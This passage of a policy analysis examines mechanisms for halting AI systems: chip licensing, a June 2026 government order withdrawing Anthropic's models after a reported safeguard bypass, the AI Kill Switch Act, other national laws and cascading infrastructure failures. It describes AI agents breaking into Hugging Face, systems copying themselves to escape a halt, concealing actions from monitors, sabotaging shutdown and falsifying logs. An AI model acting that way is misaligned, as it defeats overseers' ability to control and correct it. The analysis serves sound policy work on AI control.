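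For now, companies and legislators are focusing on where chips are located. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud providers to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November, would also require location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could carry out these checks, although its trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible."

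Foster once planned to go further. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* describes an early version of his proposal that might have prevented chips from starting up in restricted countries. The Chip Security Act leaves this out. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that, under the draft, measures such as slowing chips down would have to wait until after a feasibility study. Location checks could help officials find the hardware that a dangerous system was using, but somebody would still have to stop the system.

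### The chips already in use

CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years for enough chips to have this hardware. On that timeline, if work began at the end of 2026, licensing would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Even then, many older chips would remain. Suppose that chips last five years and that the computing capacity sold doubles every year. Four years after manufacturers start putting the mechanism into every new chip, older chips would supply only 3 percent of the world's capacity. But that would still be about half of the world's total capacity at the changeover. One dangerous system might need only a small part of it, and owners would have a reason to keep unlicensed chips running longer.

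Petrie's firmware design could cover some of these chips. In 2024, he estimated that an update could add licensing to existing chips within a year if they had the right security features, which the H100 appears to have. Governments could require owners to install the update, or make installing it a condition of buying more chips. The protection would be weaker than in purpose-built hardware, but it would work on chips that have already been made.

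Manufacturers could also keep making chips without the mechanism. CNAS thinks only a few allied countries would need to cooperate to prevent this, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. Ansari warns that their control may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. This is a reason to start early. CNAS suggests that governments could require the mechanism in new chips and leave it inactive until they needed it.

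### Who would hold the keys

A single issuer would be an obvious target. Thieves who copied its private key could license any chip that relied on it. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, all those chips would halt permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie (2025) recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup could also be stolen. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. This would limit the damage from a theft, which matters because manufacturers cannot replace a public key that is part of the circuit.

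A government that issues the licenses might abuse that power by refusing them to a company it disliked or threatening to shut down another country's data centers. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because the ability to disable chips would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, a form of control that many others would not accept. Nvidia has said that it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" in its chips. It has a commercial reason to say so, since foreign buyers may prefer chips that the US government cannot turn off.

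CNAS replies that licenses could allow the United States to relax some export restrictions, and that the system would not need to monitor users secretly. Later that year, CNAS (2024) cited Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a reliable mechanism that protects customers. The comparison is limited because the Secure Enclave mostly serves the device's owner, whereas an operating license is partly meant to overrule the chip's owner.

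Dividing the keys could make abuse harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers licenses that need signatures from any one of a group of governments, a majority of them, or all of them. If *n* parties hold keys and a license needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals will halt a chip. The table assumes five parties, each unavailable 2 percent of the time, independently of the others.

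| Signatures needed | Refusals that halt a chip | Keys needed to forge a license | Chance that outages block renewal at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 in a billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 9.6% |

If a license needs all five signatures, any one government can stop every chip, and outages will often block renewals. But if one signature is enough, the least cautious government can keep a dangerous system running. Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise, and Petrie (2024) similarly suggests requiring two thirds of the regulators. Indecision would still lead to a halt, because a license can't be renewed if three governments fail to sign, even if none of them refuses.

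Nobody has built such an arrangement for AI chips. Ansari rates the related idea of several parties jointly approving training runs as speculative, because there is no prototype and nobody has settled who should sign or what happens if one party does not respond. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes giving the signing key to a regulator, an escrow holder or a group of representatives. The key holder would also have to judge whether a system had done harm, which the hardware cannot determine.

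Even if the issuer was honest and careful, legitimate users could be harmed, because a flaw in the security blocks could stop chips that should be running, as Petrie (2025) acknowledges. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting chips continue with a basic set of safe tasks after a license expires, which would reduce the harm from both mistakes and outages.

The issuer could also refuse licenses only to the chips running the dangerous system and renew the rest. It would need accurate records of who had which chips and what was running on them. If the system had spread to chips that nobody could identify, the issuer would have to choose between letting it run and halting everyone's chips.

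## Government orders to halt: the June 2026 directive and the AI Kill Switch Act

Governments cannot yet halt a model by letting its chips' licenses lapse, so they have to order someone to stop it. The United States did so on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone within hours. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. But the order stretched a law meant for exports, and Anthropic was willing to obey it despite objecting.

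### From a warning to a withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defense. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release.

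On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat," which it did not describe.

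The models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Effective immediately, it barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply at 9:57 p.m. and, at 9:59, an error message recommending a less capable Anthropic model.

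Officials describe a longer warning. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours and that the company refused. Both accounts could be true if the 1 p.m. call was the last of several demands.

The government took most of a day to decide, and Anthropic took 4 hours and 38 minutes to carry out the order. Anthropic spent some of that time in further talks with officials, so the technical work may have been much quicker. But a dangerous system could have used the whole delay to copy itself elsewhere.

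### Disputed evidence and a borrowed law

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. In a statement quoted by Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause by Anthropic would have made the order unnecessary.

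Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing models on such evidence would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the company later gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown that report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

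This evidence favors Anthropic, which also supplied most of it. It took days to assemble, and an official who believes a cyber weapon is loose may not be able to wait that long. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies there was any real bypass, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked. Zvi would let the White House demand this in an emergency if it has a good reason.

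The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

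Using a model may not count as an export. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review considers this argument strained. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

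Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the two models had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global.

### A return in stages

Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, before Fable 5 because it could identify Mythos 5's users. On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the new letter, which lifted the license requirement for the listed organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government removed the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

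Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says they found both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report serious bypasses quickly.

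Perez points out that existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of restart, in which access returns step by step as evidence comes in. The June conditions came out of negotiation and had not been written down before the halt, so Anthropic could not have known on June 12 what it had to show to restore access to its models.

### What a cooperative withdrawal leaves untested

The June case shows that the US government can get a frontier model withdrawn worldwide within hours if one American company controls access to it and chooses to obey. It also shows that a narrow order can have a broad effect when the company lacks the records to apply it selectively. If Anthropic had verified its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans.

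The order tested little else. Anthropic could keep running both models on its own servers, as long as no foreign national used them. The models did nothing to prevent the withdrawal, and nobody had stolen a copy. Users could switch to other models, including others from Anthropic. Anthropic complied, so officials did not have to go to court or find another place to intervene. The case is therefore good evidence about withdrawing a service but weak evidence about halting a system that has escaped its developer's control.

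### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

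The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices and offers that technology to others, for example as a hosted service. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic or noncommercial providers.

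These limits would exclude the company in the rented data center scenario, a mid-sized firm that modified a licensed model for its own use. The model's original developer might well meet the three conditions, but it had no control over the modified agent.

A covered company would have to be technically able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
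- shut the technology down.

The bill does not define "shut down," so it is unclear what the fourth would add to the other three. Perez observes that none of the four applies to the servers, chips or power supply. DHS would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent work to a backup system, but it would not have to require any of them. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

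The Secretary could order a halt only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
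- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Officials would therefore not have to wait for deaths, since concealment alone would be enough. But they could not act on a forecast, however strong. The bill also sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so unless DHS heard of it sooner from someone else, an emergency order could come more than two weeks after the incident.

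All four kinds exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing." This exclusion could cover the July attack, which began in a test. DHS could answer that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," and a company resisting an order would probably argue that its test was still running.

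The bill would not have authorized the June directive either. Nothing either side disclosed about Fable fits any of the four definitions, because the concern was that people would misuse the model, not that it would act on its own. But the bill also would not stop officials from using export controls, which have fewer conditions than the new power it would give them.

### After an order: records, review and penalties

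The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify the halt by audit, inspection or similar means. According to Perez, no other American proposal requires a company to preserve the weights and telemetry. That requirement brings the halt closer to a suspension, but the bill does not mention the agent program's saved state, which an investigator would need to reconstruct a half-finished task.

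A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Orders would not expire automatically, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting the system. An unjustified halt could therefore last until the Secretary lifted it or the court intervened.

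Fines would be up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, after notice and a hearing. The higher fine would be ruinous for a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 percent of daily revenue, and paying might be cheaper than shutting down.

The bill would also excuse any violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that received an order and then found that its kill switch did not work might owe nothing if it repaired the switch in that time. Since the bill does not require companies to test their switches, many defects could stay hidden until an order revealed them.

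Congress has not passed the bill. In an interview published in August, Lieu called for passage in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). When Perez wrote in October, the bill was before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and had one cosponsor, Moran. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### California and Britain

California came closer to a law two years earlier with S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including its training and every derivative they controlled. Developers would have had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but they would still have decided whether to halt. California's current law on frontier models, S.B. 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents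 but, as Perez notes, gives nobody the authority to interrupt the model during one.

Newsom has since moved toward giving the state power to shut down AI systems. Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, describes a September executive order that told state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order did not itself require a shutoff. The recommendations came out on November 18 and are not yet law. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), they would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require independent safety testing throughout a model's development and use.

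In September, by contrast, the British government rejected an amendment that would have created a last-resort shutdown power, arguing that the country could not simply turn AI off. Britain cannot turn off AI as a whole, but the June case suggests that a government can have one company's service withdrawn. The leading developers are mostly abroad, however, so a British order might end access in Britain without stopping the model.

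### Laws already on the books

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of those seven deal with a system in operation: the European Union's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The others mostly let officials suspend a service or stop the spread of illegal content. One of the seven, California's AI Transparency Act, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made.

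Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state, a term the law does not define. The person the deployer assigns to oversee the system controls the button, and no public authority can press it or order anyone to press it. Article 93(1)(c) separately covers the general-purpose models on which such systems are built. It lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power resembles the June directive more than a halt, since it concerns the model's availability on the market.

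Legal responsibility can also move away from the company best able to stop the system. A firm that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties, although the original provider may still run the model. The two must cooperate, but mainly to show that the system meets the law's requirements, and neither has to confirm that a halted system has actually stopped.

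Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization gives much broader power. The head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies," and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so an agency could lawfully demand a shutdown that nobody has the means to carry out. And since the law names no lead agency, two agencies could make conflicting demands.

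Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a temporary suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of duties in any national law in the survey.

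### Who may stop a running model, and on what proof

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals now before the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act relies mainly on approval before release, which is a different power from halting a model that people already use. A regulator can refuse approval while it gathers evidence, but a model already in use can do harm in the meantime.

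Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill. Under that draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires the company to obey before judges become involved.

| Law or proposal | Who decides on a halt | What has to be true first | Status |
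|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | The risk is imminent and catastrophic | Draft |
| California's S.B. 1047 | Developer | The developer's own stated conditions apply | Vetoed |
| California's November recommendations | State officials | There is an emergency | Not yet law |
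| EU AI Act, article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | That person judges it necessary | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, article 93(1)(c) | European Commission | The Commission judges it necessary | Enacted |
| Korea, article 60 | Head of any central agency | Harm to life or body is imminent | In force |
| Vietnam, article 12 | State agencies, as well as the companies | There is a serious incident | In force |

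None of these sets different standards of proof for broad and narrow halts, though the trade-off that Knight's staff faced gives a simple reason to do so. If *p* is again the chance that the danger is real and *C* the cost of a needless halt, and *H* is the harm that an immediate halt would prevent, halting is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose *H* is $100 million. If suspending a few suspicious accounts costs $1 million, officials should do it when the danger is more than about 1 percent likely. If withdrawing the model from everyone costs $500 million, they should do it only when the danger is more than about 83 percent likely. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. But it allows even the mildest order only after an incident has happened, although a small measure taken earlier, on weaker evidence, might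 have prevented it.

### The dispute over government halt authority

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that endorses the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that the Act would make halts faster. Someone who notices a serious problem in another company's system may need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act, and governments have no infrastructure for halting several companies' systems at once. A standing power to order halts would have saved some time in June, when officials spent much of a day on phone calls. It would have helped less in July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing whose they were, because officials would not have known which company to order.

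Supporters also want the law to be clear. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes him as saying that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models." Perez's incident data partly support this. In 632 incidents, a stop would have been possible but nobody was in a position to make it, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal or institutional. Many of the 506 concern false or abusive content, however, which Perez chose to classify as a legal problem. Among the 35 incidents that involved autonomous agents, the technology to stop the system was missing in 30. Legal authority would therefore achieve little against the systems that the bill's sponsors worry about most unless there were also a working mechanism to stop them.

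Critics such as Klaassen and Frazier object that the bill's triggers are vague, and its definition of loss of control is a good example. Read literally, a goal that the operator did not intend could include the deletion of Summer Yue's email. Nobody would expect DHS to shut down a frontier model over one inbox, but the definition relies on the Secretary's restraint to prevent it.

That restraint is harder to rely on after June. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, and describes personality clashes behind the withdrawal. Yet that order set up a voluntary framework and expressly withheld authorization for mandatory licensing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the export controls. An administration official told Axios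 that the reason for singling out Anthropic was technical, because no other model reached the level of Mythos.

The AI Kill Switch Act would make such a campaign harder, because the Secretary would have to identify an incident, report to Congress and eventually defend the order in court. But the two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president, and the first appeal goes back to the Secretary. Leaving the law as it is would not protect companies either, since an export-control letter has even fewer checks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the June outcome on the lack of a trusted way to evaluate a model's risks and the lack of proportionate remedies.

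A halt also affects people who had no part in the dispute. The June withdrawal interrupted useful security work, which lends some support to the concern about critical infrastructure raised in the Washington Examiner article. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes critics who said the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The bill would have DHS consider backup systems, but it does not require hospitals or power companies to have them.

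The hardest objection to answer is that an American order may not reach the system that matters. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and software has few. Congress can give orders to a company that serves a model from its own servers. It has much less power over a foreign developer, and almost none over someone abroad who has downloaded the weights. Lieu's argument for urgency was about "advanced closed-weight models," which are the ones an order can reach. Frequent orders could reduce the use of those models, because foreign customers who fear losing access have a reason to move to models that American officials can't switch off. IAPP reports that the June withdrawal led to calls for that kind of independence.

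## How a failed halt could spread into social breakdown

A government order to halt an AI system may miss its target or come too late. The worst outcome people fear is social breakdown, in which so many people stop following ordinary rules and official instructions that nobody can restore essential services. Getting from a failed halt to that point would take several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

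| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The people in charge disagree about the evidence | Documented | The Fable dispute of June 2026; the blackout of 2003 |
| Nobody acts in time | Documented | Knight Capital; the July 2026 attack; the blackout of 2003 |
| An essential service fails | Documented for power and software faults, conjectured for an AI system out of control | The blackout of 2003; the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 |
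| Services that depend on it fail too | Documented and modeled | Outage records and simulations |
| The public stops trusting official instructions | Conjectured for AI | Other kinds of disaster, with mixed results |

No AI incident has gone through all five steps. If each step followed the one before it half the time (an invented figure), a loss of control would end in breakdown about 3 percent of the time. This estimate would be too low if the system caused several of the steps itself, as the agent could in the rented data center scenario from Colgan and colleagues.

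### The blackout of August 14, 2003

The best record of people failing to act while a failure spread comes from the August 2003 blackout, which cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the alarm software of the utility FirstEnergy froze at 2:14 p.m. Unlike the drivers on the Metropolitan Railway, FirstEnergy's operators took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. They didn't notice the failure because a screen with no new alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has failed.

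When the main server failed at 2:41, the alarm program moved to the backup server, still frozen, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received a page for each failure but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 3:08, saw that it was running and assumed that the alarms were working again.

Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, though none was carrying more than its emergency limit. Each shutdown pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighboring utility phoned twice about a brief failure on one of the three. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and took no action. An operator at a nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings, warning in the last call that "you're going to have a bigger problem." FirstEnergy's staff still thought the trouble was on someone else's system. The regional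 coordinator might have corrected them, but its own monitoring tools were faulty.

The remedy was load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. The operators had the authority and the duty to shed load, but they did not understand their situation well enough to try. FirstEnergy had no equipment to shed load automatically and never declared an emergency.

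The investigators' modeling suggests that cutting up to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 p.m. would have saved the line whose loss later set off the cascade. The necessary cut grew as more lines failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts could still have prevented the blackout at any time before 4:05:57, when that line shut off. After that, nobody could have stopped it, and by 4:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants were down.

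The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand, and the cut that could have prevented it was about 2.4 percent of that. By megawatts alone, making that cut was worthwhile once the chance of a full blackout passed 2.4 percent. The real threshold was probably lower, since some areas waited four days for power and a planned cut could have been much shorter.

Protective equipment helped spread the failure. Relays, which shut off a line when they detect a short circuit, could not distinguish one from the heavy flows of the cascade, so they shut off lines that had no fault. Generators shut down to avoid damage. Each shutdown protected local equipment but left a heavier burden on whatever was still running, as happened when trading firms paused separately during the Flash Crash.

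The case is strong evidence that authority and a simple remedy are not enough when people can't see what is happening. It is weaker evidence about AI, because FirstEnergy lost its alarms by accident, whereas an AI system could falsify its logs to hide a problem deliberately and for longer.

### How failures multiply

Engineers often model this kind of spread as a branching process. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, each of those may cause more, and so on. If a failure causes *R* others on average, and *R* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of

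1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

The average total is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Small reductions in *R* therefore matter most when it is close to 1. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total only from 2 to about 1.7. If *R* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may keep growing until there is nothing left to disable.

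*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) uses records of real power line outages to estimate *R* at 0.28, or about 1.4 outages for each initial one. Most events stayed small, and only 0.7 percent involved ten or more outages. But the spread of outages roughly doubled the chance of more than one outage and raised the chance of more than five about tenfold.

Cascades can also be much smaller or larger than the average. Suppose *R* is 0.9 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counting random events. The average total is ten failures, but about 41 percent of cascades end with the first failure, and about 17 percent go beyond ten. A region could, by luck, have several harmless failures in a row and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

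Looking at one service in isolation is also misleading. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the model to several kinds of failure. Power and communications are a natural example, since grid operators need communications to control the grid and communications equipment needs electricity. The figures below are invented.

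| Initial failure | Further power failures | Further communications failures |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Communications | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An engineer who studied only the grid would use *R* = 0.3 and expect a single power failure to lead to about 1.4 power failures in total. But each failure in this example causes 0.7 others across power and communications, so a single power failure leads to about 3.3 failures in total, 2.2 in power and 1.1 in communications.

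Other services depend on electricity in similar ways. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites a simulation in which power cuts from a hurricane reduced the resilience of a drinking water system by nearly half. It also reports how much other services depended on restored power to recover: 89 percent for water, 93 percent for telecommunications and 77 percent for hospitals.

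The branching model has serious limits. It does not represent the physics of a failure, and it counts a lost traffic light and a lost hospital equally. It usually treats *R* as constant, although in 2003 the first three major lines failed over 36 minutes, and hundreds of generators then failed within a few minutes. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) cautions that maps of which systems connect to which can mislead too, because failures also travel through the way people operate the equipment. Nobody has measured *R* for failures caused by an out-of-control AI system.

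Systems can also fail at the same time without one failure causing another. If ten hospitals lose their records on the same morning, the failure may have spread from one to the next, or all ten may use the same faulty software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes these two mechanisms and warns that correlation alone does not show a cascade. A shared weakness increases *N*, the number of initial failures, in the formula for the average total, *N*/(1 − *R*).

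AI could plausibly increase both *N* and *R*. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, predicts that services relying on the same models will fail together and that new software connections will spread failures faster than people can intervene. It also suggests that AI systems meant for defense could become part of a cascade. These effects remain conjecture because, according to the survey, the empirical evidence is sparse.

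### When the halt starts the cascade

Halting an AI system can start the same process, because the halt also stops whatever useful work the system was doing. During the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's staff discussed a complete restart of the control software, which would have fixed the alarms. Although they badly needed working alarms, the operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

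Perez's scenario of an agent that diverts power from desalination plants presents the same difficulty. Suppose a city has two days of stored water and its plants take four days to restart. Even if officials halt the agent the moment the plants go down, the city will be short of water for two days. Each day they spend arguing about the evidence adds another day of shortage. Perez notes that something similar has already happened without any AI, when a bloom of microscopic organisms shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

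An outage in July 2024 shows what can happen when many machines stop at once. CrowdStrike, the security company that later worked for OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident, makes software that runs on its customers' computers to detect attacks. At 4:09 UTC on July 19, it released a routine update, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was faulty and made the Windows computers that received it crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was far greater than that percentage suggests because CrowdStrike's customers included hospitals and airlines.

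A corrected file was available by 5:27 UTC, 78 minutes after the faulty one. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* explains that some computers crashed before they could receive it. Staff had to apply a workaround on those computers instead. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the release.

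Those computers stopped by accident, but a deliberate halt could do similar damage. If one mechanism can stop every copy of a widely used model, a mistaken order or a software fault could stop hospitals and airlines along with the dangerous system. The restart method also has to work while everything is stopped. CrowdStrike sent its fix over a connection that the broken machines couldn't maintain. Similarly, a halt that cut a model's servers off from the network could prevent the restart command from reaching them.

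### Fallbacks for services that depend on AI

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities keep a minimum of service going during a halt, but this leaves open how much is enough. Suppose an agent handles 1,200 medicine orders a day for the hospital group, and the staff can process 240 by hand. The group has to decide in advance which 240 matter most, because nobody will have time to sort them during an emergency.

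It also has to plan for the backlog. If the halt lasts three days, 2,880 orders will be waiting when it ends. If the agent can then handle 1,500 orders a day and 1,200 new ones arrive daily, it can clear only 300 old orders a day. Catching up will take nearly ten days, so the pharmacy will be disrupted for almost two weeks in all.

An older and weaker AI model could replace much of the lost capacity, and switching to it would be quicker than calling in staff. But it has to be independent of the system it replaces. If both models run on the same cloud service, one halt may stop both. A model from the same family may also share the fault that made the halt necessary. For work that keeps people alive, a manual procedure or simple conventional software is safer, if staff practice using it. A hospital could run its pharmacy without the agent for an hour each month, much as it tests its emergency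 generators.

The way failures spread is a good argument for making fallbacks a legal duty. If *R* is 0.9 and fallbacks prevent half of the further failures, *R* drops to 0.45, and the average total falls from ten failures to fewer than two. Much of that benefit goes to other organizations. A water company that pays for a fallback also protects the hospitals it supplies, but it can't charge them for that protection, so it is likely to spend too little if fallbacks are voluntary.

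Fallbacks also make it easier to decide on a halt. In the earlier example, officials had to be about 83 percent sure of the danger before withdrawing a model from everyone, because a needless halt would cost $500 million. If fallbacks reduced that cost to $50 million, they would need to be only about 33 percent sure.

These requirements should be proportionate. A shop that uses AI to write advertisements can simply wait for the model to come back.

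### Plans and rehearsals

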